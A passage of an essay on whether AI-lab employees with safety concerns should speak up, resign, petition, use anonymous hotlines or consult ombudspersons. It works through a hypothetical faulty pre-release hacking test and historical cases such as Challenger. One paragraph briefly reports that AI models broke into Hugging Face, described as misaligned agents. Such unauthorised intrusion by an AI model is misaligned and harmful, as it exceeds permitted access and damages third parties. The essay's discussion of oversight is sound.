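Insiders are seldom the only people who know a fact. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, most people who kept quiet about a problem thought their coworkers knew about it too. Omar may have read the same logs as Ruth, and the person who set the time limit certainly knows it exists. If so, others at the company will still have the information after Ruth leaves. The company could still fail to use it, as NASA failed to use what its insiders knew before it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986.

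The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, which had joints sealed with rubber O-rings. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's engineers had for years been discussing problems with the joints, especially problems in cold weather. On the afternoon before the launch, they learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F. In the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past a seal and left jet-black soot in the grease behind it.

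That evening the engineers told Marshall's managers by telephone that they would not recommend launching below 53°F, and faxed charts to support this. They were making a specific claim about a part, a temperature and a launch, and a competent stranger could have checked the flight records behind it.

The Thiokol engineers who opposed launching Challenger couldn't say how likely the seals were to fail. When someone asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data and had been trying to get it since October. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F, and Boisjoly replied that the leak on an earlier cold flight had been much worse. A senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, talked for about thirty minutes, told their vice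 president of engineering to "put on his management hat", and came back recommending launch. The vice president later testified that they had slipped into trying to prove that the rocket wouldn't work, when normally they had to show that it would.

Marshall's shuttle project manager, Stanley Reinartz, later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of NASA management. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The officials who approved the launch therefore didn't know that the engineers had advised against it, or that some of them still did. They also didn't know that flying with the O-ring problem was formally restricted, or that a Marshall manager had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing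 all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission judged it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. That may be too confident, since the Commission was writing after the explosion, and several experienced managers had heard the engineers' case and launched anyway. But the information didn't reach the people making the decision, even though no one had quit, the charts existed, and perhaps a dozen people at Thiokol could have explained them. The Commission also found that NASA minimized the joint problems in its briefings and reports to management as they grew, so years of paperwork had done little to inform them.

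The case limits the argument about quiet departure in two ways. First, a specific claim is not enough if the people who hear it don't pass it on. NASA set up formal channels for dissent only after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Second, records may be more useful for an investigation than for the decision itself. The faxed charts helped the Commission reconstruct in detail what the engineers had known. If Boisjoly had resigned quietly in 1985 and left no charts, the Commission would have had a harder time, but the launch might still have gone ahead.

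### When there is no hidden fact

Some people leave because they disagree with a decision that everyone can see. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a formal model of civil servants who care about policy. When a president imposes a policy they dislike, some of them quit to avoid being implicated, though they haven't discovered anything the president doesn't know. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit, while some officials with more extreme views stay and wait for the president to leave, so the people who resign are not necessarily the most alarmed.

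Coxon's objection to racing towards superintelligence was largely of this sort. Colleagues such as Evan Hubinger shared it, so Anthropic still had people who held that opinion when Coxon left.

When someone leaves without a specific claim, the company can still lose their reasoning. Suppose Ruth resigns because she thinks a plan to halve testing time is reckless. Everyone knows about the plan, but perhaps only she has worked out that the three longest tests won't fit into it. Her judgment about the company's direction rests partly on that calculation, which somebody else could check, but the company loses it when she leaves unless she writes it down. If she simply weighs speed against safety differently from her director, a record of her reasons might help a future board understand the dispute but would be unlikely to uncover a fault.

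### Claims that are wrong or dangerous to publish

Specific claims can also mislead people. In the invented example, 45 of the 95 engineers who made one were mistaken, and each mistake would have taken up somebody's time and perhaps delayed a safe release. Most of these errors are easy to correct, though, because people know from the claim where to look.

Encouraging claims has another drawback. *Whistleblowing*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, models an employee whose effort determines how good a project is, a manager who can approve the project and discipline the employee, and a politician who can overrule the manager. By going to the politician, the employee reveals how good the project is. But protecting employees who do this can make it harder for the manager to motivate them to work. At an AI developer, a careless engineer might hope that a complaint would protect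 him from dismissal. That is a reason to check claims quickly and to protect only honest ones, but the drawback seems small compared with releasing an AI model on the strength of a faulty test.

Useful detail can be dangerous. Ruth could help a criminal by publishing the logs if they show which hacking techniques the model had nearly mastered when the test's time ran out. But she can give the logs and the count of unfinished tasks privately to the board's safety committee, and tell the public only that she reported a scoring fault in a pre-release test on a certain date. A reporter could then ask the company whether it had rerun the test, and the question would reveal nothing about hacking.

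## What a departure does to the influence of those who stay

When an employee resigns over a safety problem, colleagues who share the concern lose an ally. If Ruth resigns, Omar has to argue about the time limit on his own. But the director who dismissed them both may then wonder whether Omar will leave too, and start listening to him. Hirschman gave reasons to expect both effects. Which is stronger depends largely on how many like-minded people remain, and on whether managers think those people would leave too.

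### The best critics may go first

Hirschman used schools to explain the first effect. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education notice early and move their children to private schools. These parents would also have pestered the principal, so the school can keep getting worse with less protest. Their equivalent at an AI developer is an engineer who reads test logs without being asked.

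The most worried people don't always leave first, and Cameron and de Figueiredo's model of civil servants is one example of this. The first to leave may just be those with the best job offers.

### When managers take the threat seriously

Hirschman's second claim was that the possibility of exit gives a complaint its force, as it did in the game between Ruth and her company. In that game the company knew whether she would leave if it ignored her, but real managers have to guess the probability, *q*. With the same payoffs, the company gets *L*, the value of keeping her, if it gives way, and an average of 1 + (1 − *q*)*L* if it ignores her. Giving way is therefore better when *qL*, the expected loss from her leaving, is greater than 1, the gain from ignoring her.

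Now suppose that Ruth, Omar and a third engineer, Mei, object together, and that each is worth 0.6 to the company. The table shows the company's expected loss from ignoring the objectors who remain.

| Still at the company | Managers think each has a 50% chance of leaving | Managers are sure each would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Omar and Mei | 0.9 (ignores them) | 1.8 (gives way) |
| Omar and Mei | 0.6 (ignores them) | 1.2 (gives way) |
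| Mei | 0.3 (ignores her) | 0.6 (ignores her) |

If managers start out doubting that the three are serious about leaving, they ignore all of them. Ruth then resigns, which convinces managers that the other two are serious and raises the expected loss from 0.9 to 1.2, so her departure has helped Omar and Mei. If Omar follows her, Mei is alone and the company can ignore her again. Ruth's departure could also backfire immediately if managers decide that she was the only one serious about leaving.

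When a threat to resign works, no resignation follows. In March 2004 James Comey, the US deputy attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, were ready to resign over a secret surveillance program that Justice Department lawyers thought partly unlawful. President George W. Bush agreed to change the program, and they stayed. The public heard about the dispute three years later. Anyone who judges the power of exit only by actual resignations will miss cases like this and underestimate that power.

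### Harm that follows the leaver

Hirschman noticed that some organizations produce things that people can't escape by leaving. Economists call the good ones, such as clean air, public goods. A customer who switches to a better brand of toaster can forget about the old one, but parents who choose a private school still have to live in a town where the public school teaches most of the children badly. Similarly, Ruth's resignation won't protect her if the model she tested breaks into her hospital's computers.

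Someone in that position may stay too long because she thinks things will get worse without her, and the worse they get, the more the company seems to need her. Hirschman had in mind officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration. One former official, James Thomson, described how the administration tamed its doubters by giving them a regular chance to object. The doubters felt they had done their duty, and everyone else felt they had heard the other side. Johnson is said to have greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A safety researcher who objects to every release risks the same treatment, because colleagues can predict her objections and discount them in advance.

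An employee with safety concerns can leave and campaign from outside, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he helped organize the Right to Warn letter. She can then speak more freely, but she no longer sees the logs, and what she knows goes out of date quickly.

### Protest resignations in Washington

*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, covers senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly. Many of the others had also disagreed with a policy but left with a polite letter. Those who spoke out seldom held comparable office again, while those who left quietly returned much more often. British ministers who resigned in protest did better, because they kept their seats in Parliament and could wait for another chance at office.

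Officials who no longer wanted a government job had less reason to be polite, so this doesn't prove that speaking out ruined anyone's career. But the comparison with Britain suggests that people protest more readily when they have somewhere to go. AI researchers, like the British ministers, often do. Jan Leike publicly attacked OpenAI's priorities and was working at Anthropic within weeks. A job at another developer is little help to someone who thinks every developer is reckless. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

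### Unions and petitions

An employee who complains alone takes all the risk for a benefit that everyone shares. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that unions partly solve this problem by complaining on behalf of everyone, including people who can't afford to leave. They found that union members quit much less often than similar workers on similar pay. Union members were also less satisfied with their jobs, which Freeman and Medoff took as a sign that unions encourage people to voice complaints instead of leaving.

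Later studies have mostly confirmed that unionized workplaces have lower quit rates, but they disagree about the reason. Rosemary Batt, Alexander Colvin and Jeffrey Keefe found in 2002 that unionized workplaces in American telecommunications had fewer resignations, even after accounting for pay and other personnel practices. Grievance procedures at non-union workplaces made no clear difference to resignations. In the trucking industry, John Delery and colleagues found in 2000 that better pay and benefits explained much of the union effect, while voice procedures explained little of it. Neither study measured whether managers fixed what workers complained about.

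Few AI researchers have a union that bargains for them, so they mostly use petitions. The clearest success was at Google, where more than three thousand employees signed a letter in April 2018 demanding that the company leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The staff campaign very probably caused this, since managers had wanted the work and reportedly told employees that the backlash had badly hurt the company. The signatories had made a specific demand of their own employer, and some had shown they would leave over it. But Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

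### The founders of Anthropic

The departure that led to Anthropic was probably the most consequential exit from an AI developer. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The parting was polite in public. Amodei later said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

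*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a careful company was supposed to improve the whole industry by publishing its safety methods, attracting good staff and pushing its rivals to match it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company normally learns very little from a rejected offer, but a stated reason gives it something close to a specific claim.

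Amodei runs the company that benefits from these conversations, and he names no rival that changed its mind. Safety frameworks offer a partial test of his account. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the next May. The order fits it, but outside evaluators were promoting the idea at the time, and the British government had asked the companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably helped, but some version of the frameworks would probably have appeared without it.

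The exit had drawbacks too. OpenAI lost a group of senior people who cared about safety and had the standing to argue for it, which is what Hirschman would have feared, and it now faced a strong competitor. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody can say how OpenAI would have developed if the group had stayed. They might have slowed it down, or they might have argued for years without changing its decisions.

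### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The employees' threat to leave very likely decided the outcome. Investors and Microsoft were also pressing for Altman's return, but the directors could have resisted investors longer than they could have run a company with no staff. Almost everyone had signed and everyone had another job to go to, so *q* was high and *L* was close to the value of the whole company.

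The staff's demands were not about safety, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, who had written the memo accusing Altman of lying, also signed the letter. The threat to quit strengthened the employees as a group but weakened the board, to which a worried minority might have taken their concerns. Such a threat helps hard-to-replace employees get what most of them want, which may not be caution.

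### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that progress. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

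The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a count of signatures from that evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. It makes a sharp contrast with the letter of 2023:

| | Signed | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | over 700 | about 770 | over 90% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
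| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later reached 394, according to Korbak and colleagues. The shares matter less than they would in a strike, because the signatories weren't threatening to leave or opposing their managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios, 2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, saw bad faith in this, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

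The signatories answered that a company that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful rival. If they are right, pressure on one employer would achieve little, and it makes sense for staff and managers to address the government together. The petition may also have helped employees who want to raise the subject at work. John Schulman wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who worries about the pace now knows that hundreds of colleagues do too, including her chief scientist. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to their employers.

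The statement needed vague wording to get broad support. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi replied that fewer people would have signed a stronger version. The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

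Some of what the petition's signers asked for has since begun. According to Amodei, by November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had backed an accord that encourages companies to let in outside evaluators. The petition probably deserves little of the credit. It appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the break-in had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. Anthropic had also argued in June, before the petition, that the world lacked tools for pacing. The petition's most visible effect was probably on vocabulary, since politicians and chief executives were soon talking about "pacing" too.

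### Staff who agreed with a departing colleague

Coxon's resignation in September led several people who still worked at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, to speak up. According to paddo, colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate". For at least a few days, those who stayed were more outspoken, and journalists who might have ignored another statement from Hubinger were eager to quote him. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later said their firing discouraged former colleagues from speaking up. Employees learn from a departure what their employer will tolerate, and they draw very different conclusions from a dismissal than from a resignation.

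Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman made a similar commitment the same day. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Coxon may well have affected when Amodei published his essay and how many people read it, but the timing is weak evidence that he and his colleagues prompted it. A detailed three-step plan probably took longer than four days to prepare. Amodei gave two other reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. A chief executive has some motive not to admit that his staff pushed him, but Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest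 Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also puts the break-in first among the causes of the wider shift in opinion, followed by fears of misuse and the accumulation of warnings. Dated drafts of the essay would show whether Coxon affected its content.

### Whether to stay

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Stanciuc describes both choices as responses to one trap, in which everybody believes the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about whether this was a good enough reason to keep working there.

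Coxon and Hubinger could both be right, because they did different jobs. Coxon worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable. If he thought models were improving too fast, doing his job well made the problem slightly worse. Hubinger works on alignment, so he can think the race is reckless and still believe his own work reduces the danger. Ruth's job is closer to Hubinger's. If she leaves, the company will release models just as quickly, possibly with worse tests.

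How much an employee achieves by staying depends on who would replace her. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance each year of getting a dangerous fault fixed, and her replacement would have a 3 percent chance. Staying then adds two percentage points, not five. If she could add three points by working for an outside evaluator, she should go, even though she is good at her current job and her team would miss her.

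Staying has a less obvious drawback for people who speak in public. Companies let employees give interviews partly because they trust them not to cause embarrassment, so employees tend to soften what they say. Listeners may conclude that the experts are not very worried about safety. Defenders of staying reply that a blunt memo to colleagues can change more minds than a blunt interview, and that an employee who embarrasses the company loses the influence she stayed for. This is a good argument for someone who does write the memo, but someone with $1.2 million in unvested shares has a financial reason to accept it whether or not she writes one.

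If every worried engineer accepts the argument that someone less careful would take their place, none of them will leave, even when a joint threat to resign would have changed the company's plans. Ruth might have more influence if she asked Omar and Mei what they would do instead of deciding alone.

Ruth can also guard against staying too long by writing down in advance what would make her leave, for example a second release in which the company counts unfinished tasks as failures. That condition depends on specific evidence, unlike Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If she tells her director about the condition while there is still time to rerun the test, he also has a reason to act before she leaves.

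## Anonymous reporting lines

If Ruth tells her director what would make her leave, he knows who is complaining. An anonymous reporting line, often called a hotline, lets her complain about the time limit without giving her name. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one. US law requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Most large companies pay an outside vendor to operate the line.

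### From first message to closure

Ruth opens the vendor's web page on her own phone and selects her employer. She describes the problem, where and when it happened, who knew and how serious it is, and leaves the name field blank. She receives a case number and sets a password, which let her return to the case without identifying herself. If she loses them, the vendor can't send her new ones because it doesn't know who she is.

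The vendor forwards the report to someone the company has chosen, such as its general counsel or head of internal audit. That person triages it, deciding whether it needs an investigation, how urgent it is and who should handle it. The investigator reads the logs. If he can't tell which version of the test Ruth means, he posts a question in the case file, which she logs in to answer. He then closes the case as substantiated, unsubstantiated or lacking enough information, and may post a note telling her the outcome.

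The exchange depends on Ruth returning to her case. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations that use the vendor's software. At the median organization, 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to their case at least once. The median time to close a case was 28 days, and 11 percent of organizations typically closed cases in under ten days. Ruth has nine days before the release, so she should put the release date in the first sentence of her report.

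Some lines don't work at all. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, the business professor Eugene Soltes (2018) sent invented questions about possible misconduct to nearly 250 large American companies. More than 90 percent replied in good time, which suggests that most hotlines are not just for show. But a fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone number or a dead link. One accepted "anonymous" emails only from company accounts. At another, an employee used caller ID to ring him back. Phone operators varied so much in how well they took down reports that Soltes submitted his questions only in writing, which is probably also the better choice for an engineer with a technical complaint.

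A prompt reply doesn't mean anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security systems company, who found more than seven hotline calls over two years that could have exposed one theft scheme. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and he thought properly investigating the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

Companies also rarely tell people who report concerns what happened, because of privacy and the risk of lawsuits. That is reasonable when a colleague has been dismissed, but it doesn't justify silence about a faulty test, since the company can tell Ruth, without naming anyone, that it reran the test. If she hears nothing, she may conclude that reporting is pointless.

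### When only four people know

If Ruth reports anonymously, the recipient can't reveal her name, even under pressure from her boss, because he doesn't know it. A confidential report lets him phone her with questions, but she has to trust him to keep his promise not to name her.

An anonymous reporting line doesn't protect an employee much if the contents of her report identify her. Suppose a time limit stopped forty-one tasks, and only Ruth, Omar, Mei and the man who set the limit know that number. When he hears that someone has reported it, he knows it was one of the other three. If Ruth argued about the limit in Tuesday's meeting, he will be nearly sure it was her. He could also guess wrong and retaliate against Omar.

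Ruth can make herself harder to identify by writing only that someone should check how the scoring program treats unfinished tasks in the hacking test. Dozens of colleagues might have written that, and the investigator would still know where to look. The investigator can help by requesting the logs of several tests at once, so that the test team can't tell which one prompted the request. This won't always work, because some faults are so obscure that any description of them identifies the person who found them.

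### Do hotlines prevent trouble?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used NAVEX data to analyze nearly two million hotline reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. They could see each report's type, how much of the form the reporter had filled in, how often managers opened the file and how the case ended, but not what anyone had written.

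A study of internal reporting hotlines tested whether companies that get more reports later face more lawsuits and fines, because they have more problems, or fewer, because reports help managers fix problems early. It found that more reports preceded fewer lawsuits and fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes the researchers' results from an earlier version of the study. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year. Over three years, it had 6.9 percent fewer and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

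This is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned hotlines or reports to companies. Suppose 100 well-run companies each get 20 reports and face two lawsuits, 100 badly run ones each get five reports and face four lawsuits, and the reports themselves change nothing. The companies with more reports would still have half as many lawsuits. Stubben and Welch partly addressed this by comparing hotline use in one year with lawsuits in later years, and by adjusting for company size and other known influences on lawsuits. But they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a company well run, which matters because they found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. The risk of lawsuits could also affect the number of reports. They mention that managers may see a hotline as a paper trail that opponents could demand in court, so a company that expects lawsuits has a motive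 to discourage reports.

The negative result makes it unlikely that a busy hotline mainly indicates a troubled company. It is much less clear that a hotline would catch a bad safety test. More than half of the reports in the study were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1 percent were about workplace safety. Use was also low in the computer industry, at 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees compared with 26 in utilities, according to NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018). At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would get about 28 reports a year, most of them probably about personnel matters.

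A stronger test would give a hotline to randomly chosen offices and compare how many faults managers discovered in offices with and without one. The trial in Indian garment factories randomized who could give anonymous feedback, but it measured whether workers stayed, not whether managers fixed anything.

### Anonymous reports and missing detail

At the median organization in NAVEX's 2025 data, investigators substantiated 34 percent of anonymous reports and 50 percent of named ones. These rates exclude cases closed for lack of information, so the gap across all reports may be wider. For example, if investigators closed 40 of every 100 anonymous reports and 10 of every 100 named ones for that reason, they would substantiate about 20 of the 100 anonymous reports and 45 of the 100 named ones.

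Part of the gap arises because people report different things anonymously. These figures pool all the reports of each type:

| Type of report, 2025 | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |

Ruth's chances are probably better than 34 percent, because her report would resemble one about a data leak, which an investigator can check in the company's systems. A harassment case, by contrast, may come down to one person's word against another's.

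Another part of the gap may come from investigators trying less hard. James Hunton and Jacob Rose gave 83 experienced members of company audit committees a hypothetical allegation of financial fraud by executives, from either an anonymous or a named whistleblower. The directors found the anonymous allegation less credible, according to University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010). They would have spent about $24,000 investigating it, compared with $40,000 for the one from a named whistleblower, strategy+business reported. A study of 84 senior internal auditors had similar results, according to the Journal of Accountancy, which recommends taking the same steps for every complaint, anonymous or not.

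Hunton and Rose also found that directors doubted an allegation more when it threatened their own reputations. This is worrying for an AI developer, because a board committee that accepted last year's hacking test would look bad if this year's test turned out to have the same fault as last year's. The directors in the experiment weren't risking anything real, though, and might be more careful with an actual complaint. Rose wanted an independent third party to judge anonymous allegations.

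Welch and Stubben (2020) wrote in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that reports with few details were particularly helpful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees send a few lines to see who answers, and explain the rest once they trust that person. But 71.5 percent of the reporters in their data had given their names, so an investigator could call them. A vague anonymous report is useful in this way only if the person who sent it follows up.

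CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) found that managers were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. It suggests this is because people seldom pass on petty complaints that aren't their own. Managers decided which reports counted as substantiated, so the figure partly reflects what they believe. Still, secondhand reporting may preserve some of what a departing employee knows. If Ruth explains the time limit to a friend on another team before she leaves, he can report it, and he isn't one of the four obvious suspects.

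### Incident reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2011), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting program in May 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in April 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead, under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA can't punish pilots, and the system's director works for NASA, though the FAA provides much of the money. NASA (2016) calls this independence necessary for building trust.

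Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles them. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter. NASA then removes everything that identifies the person, sends back the strip of the form with their name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Reports are therefore confidential at first, so that analysts can ask follow-up questions, and close to anonymous afterwards.

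Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license as long as the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. This waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

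NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, publishes many reports without names in a public database, and puts out a monthly newsletter of lessons. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts. After one alert that year about a confusing taxiway, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. NASA cannot order such changes. The totals show that people in aviation use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

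An AI version could spread warnings between competitors. If Ruth's company quietly corrects its scoring program, another developer may keep counting unfinished tasks as failures. An independent body could publish the fault without naming her or her employer, and every developer could then check its own tests.

The rest of NASA's system would be harder to copy. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, so any one pilot is hard to identify. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers might guess which one had the faulty test. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it controls the punishment, but Ruth mostly fears her boss, and a regulator's promise of leniency wouldn't bind him. The system is also meant for learning from mistakes, and NASA (2017) states that it is not for whistleblowing or enforcement. If Ruth thought someone had deliberately set the time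 limit to get a low score, she would need to tell somebody who could investigate that person.

### What a line can keep when someone leaves

A good reporting line could prevent the most serious loss in Ruth's case. She can write a few sentences explaining that a time limit distorted the hacking test and which logs show it, and the company will still have the report after she leaves. She can even file it after she resigns, because many companies accept reports from outsiders. Her case number still lets her log in once her work account is closed, so she can send follow-up messages with her estimate of how dangerous the model might be and suggest a second run.

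A system that sorts reports into true and false handles disagreements of judgment badly. Soltes asked companies whether a company should let a city council member use its parking lot for his child's school when he might later influence its zoning. Forty-six companies answered without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. If compliance staff differ that much on that question, they are unlikely to settle whether a developer should halve its testing time. Jacob Coxon's objection to the race for superintelligence, which alleged no breach, would have been even harder for them to resolve.

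An anonymous line is also of little use to someone who can't yet put a concern into words. Before Ruth counted the unfinished tasks, she may have felt only that the model's score looked too low. On the form, she would have had to say what happened, when, and who was responsible, and she had no answers. She could have sent two vague sentences and hoped for a patient investigator, but more likely she would have closed the page. She needed to talk confidentially with someone who could help her work out whether there was anything to report.

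## Ombudspersons

Ruth could talk to an organizational ombudsperson before she has anything to report. The employer appoints this person to hear any concern about work from anyone on the staff and help them decide what to do about it. Universities, United Nations agencies and US federal agencies often have one, and so do some companies.

### Four standards

The profession works to four standards, which Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, explain:

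- Independence: the ombudsperson works outside the management line, reports to the highest level possible, and has no other job that could compromise the role.
- Impartiality: she may argue for a fair process but doesn't take anyone's side.
- Confidentiality: she doesn't reveal who came to her or what they said unless the visitor agrees, the law requires it, or she judges that serious harm is imminent.
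- Informality: she makes no management decisions, runs no formal investigations and keeps no case records that identify anyone.

Each standard depends on the others. An ombudsperson who ran investigations would have to keep files, and managers or lawyers could then ask for them. Informality also affects what lawyers call notice. If Ruth tells someone with authority to fix a problem, a court may treat the company as knowing about it and having to respond. Talking to a properly set up ombudsperson generally doesn't put the company on notice, so Ruth can discuss the problem without starting a formal process.

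Job titles can be misleading, because some corporations call their compliance officers ombudsmen. The roles differ mainly in what happens to the information:

| Role | Works for | Investigates? | What happens to Ruth's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational ombudsperson | The employer, as a neutral | No | Ruth decides, with rare exceptions |
| Human resources | Management | Personnel complaints | The company may have to act on it |
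| Compliance officer | The company | Yes | It becomes a formal report |
| Company lawyer | The company | Often | The company decides who hears it |
| Public ombudsman | The public | Yes, with official powers | It becomes a complaint against an agency |

### One visit

Suppose Ruth hasn't yet counted the unfinished tasks. She has only noticed that the model scored lower on the hacking test than she expected, given how well it writes code. She goes to see Grace, the company's ombudsperson.

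Grace first explains that the conversation is off the record, that she will destroy any notes that could identify Ruth, and that telling her doesn't count as telling the company. She also explains the exception for imminent serious harm, which could be hard to apply at an AI developer. A hunch about a low score wouldn't qualify, but forty-one unfinished tasks nine days before a release might, and Grace alone would decide. She should tell visitors in advance how she interprets the exception, since an engineer who can't predict whether it will apply may stay away.

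Grace then asks which results surprised Ruth, what she had expected, and what she would need to see to stop worrying. Ruth says she would stop if she knew the model had failed the tasks without being interrupted. She can check this in the logs, which she already has access to, so she goes back to her desk and counts how many tasks the model got to finish. If it had finished all ninety, she could have dropped the matter without accusing anyone.

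When she returns with the number forty-one, they discuss what she could do. The options below are based on *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do?* (Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider, 2020) and other accounts of the job.

| Option | Who learns that Ruth raised it | What the company has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth rehearses with Grace, then talks to the test team | The test team | Whatever Ruth puts in writing |
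| Ruth uses the hotline or files a formal disagreement | Depends on the channel | A case file |
| Grace delivers an unsigned, sealed letter from Ruth | Only Grace, unless the details identify Ruth | The letter |
| Grace tells the head of safety without naming Ruth | Only Grace, unless the details identify Ruth | Whatever the head of safety writes down |
| Grace suggests that every test report should give the number of unfinished tasks | Only Grace | A count for every test |
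| Ruth does nothing | Only Grace | Nothing |

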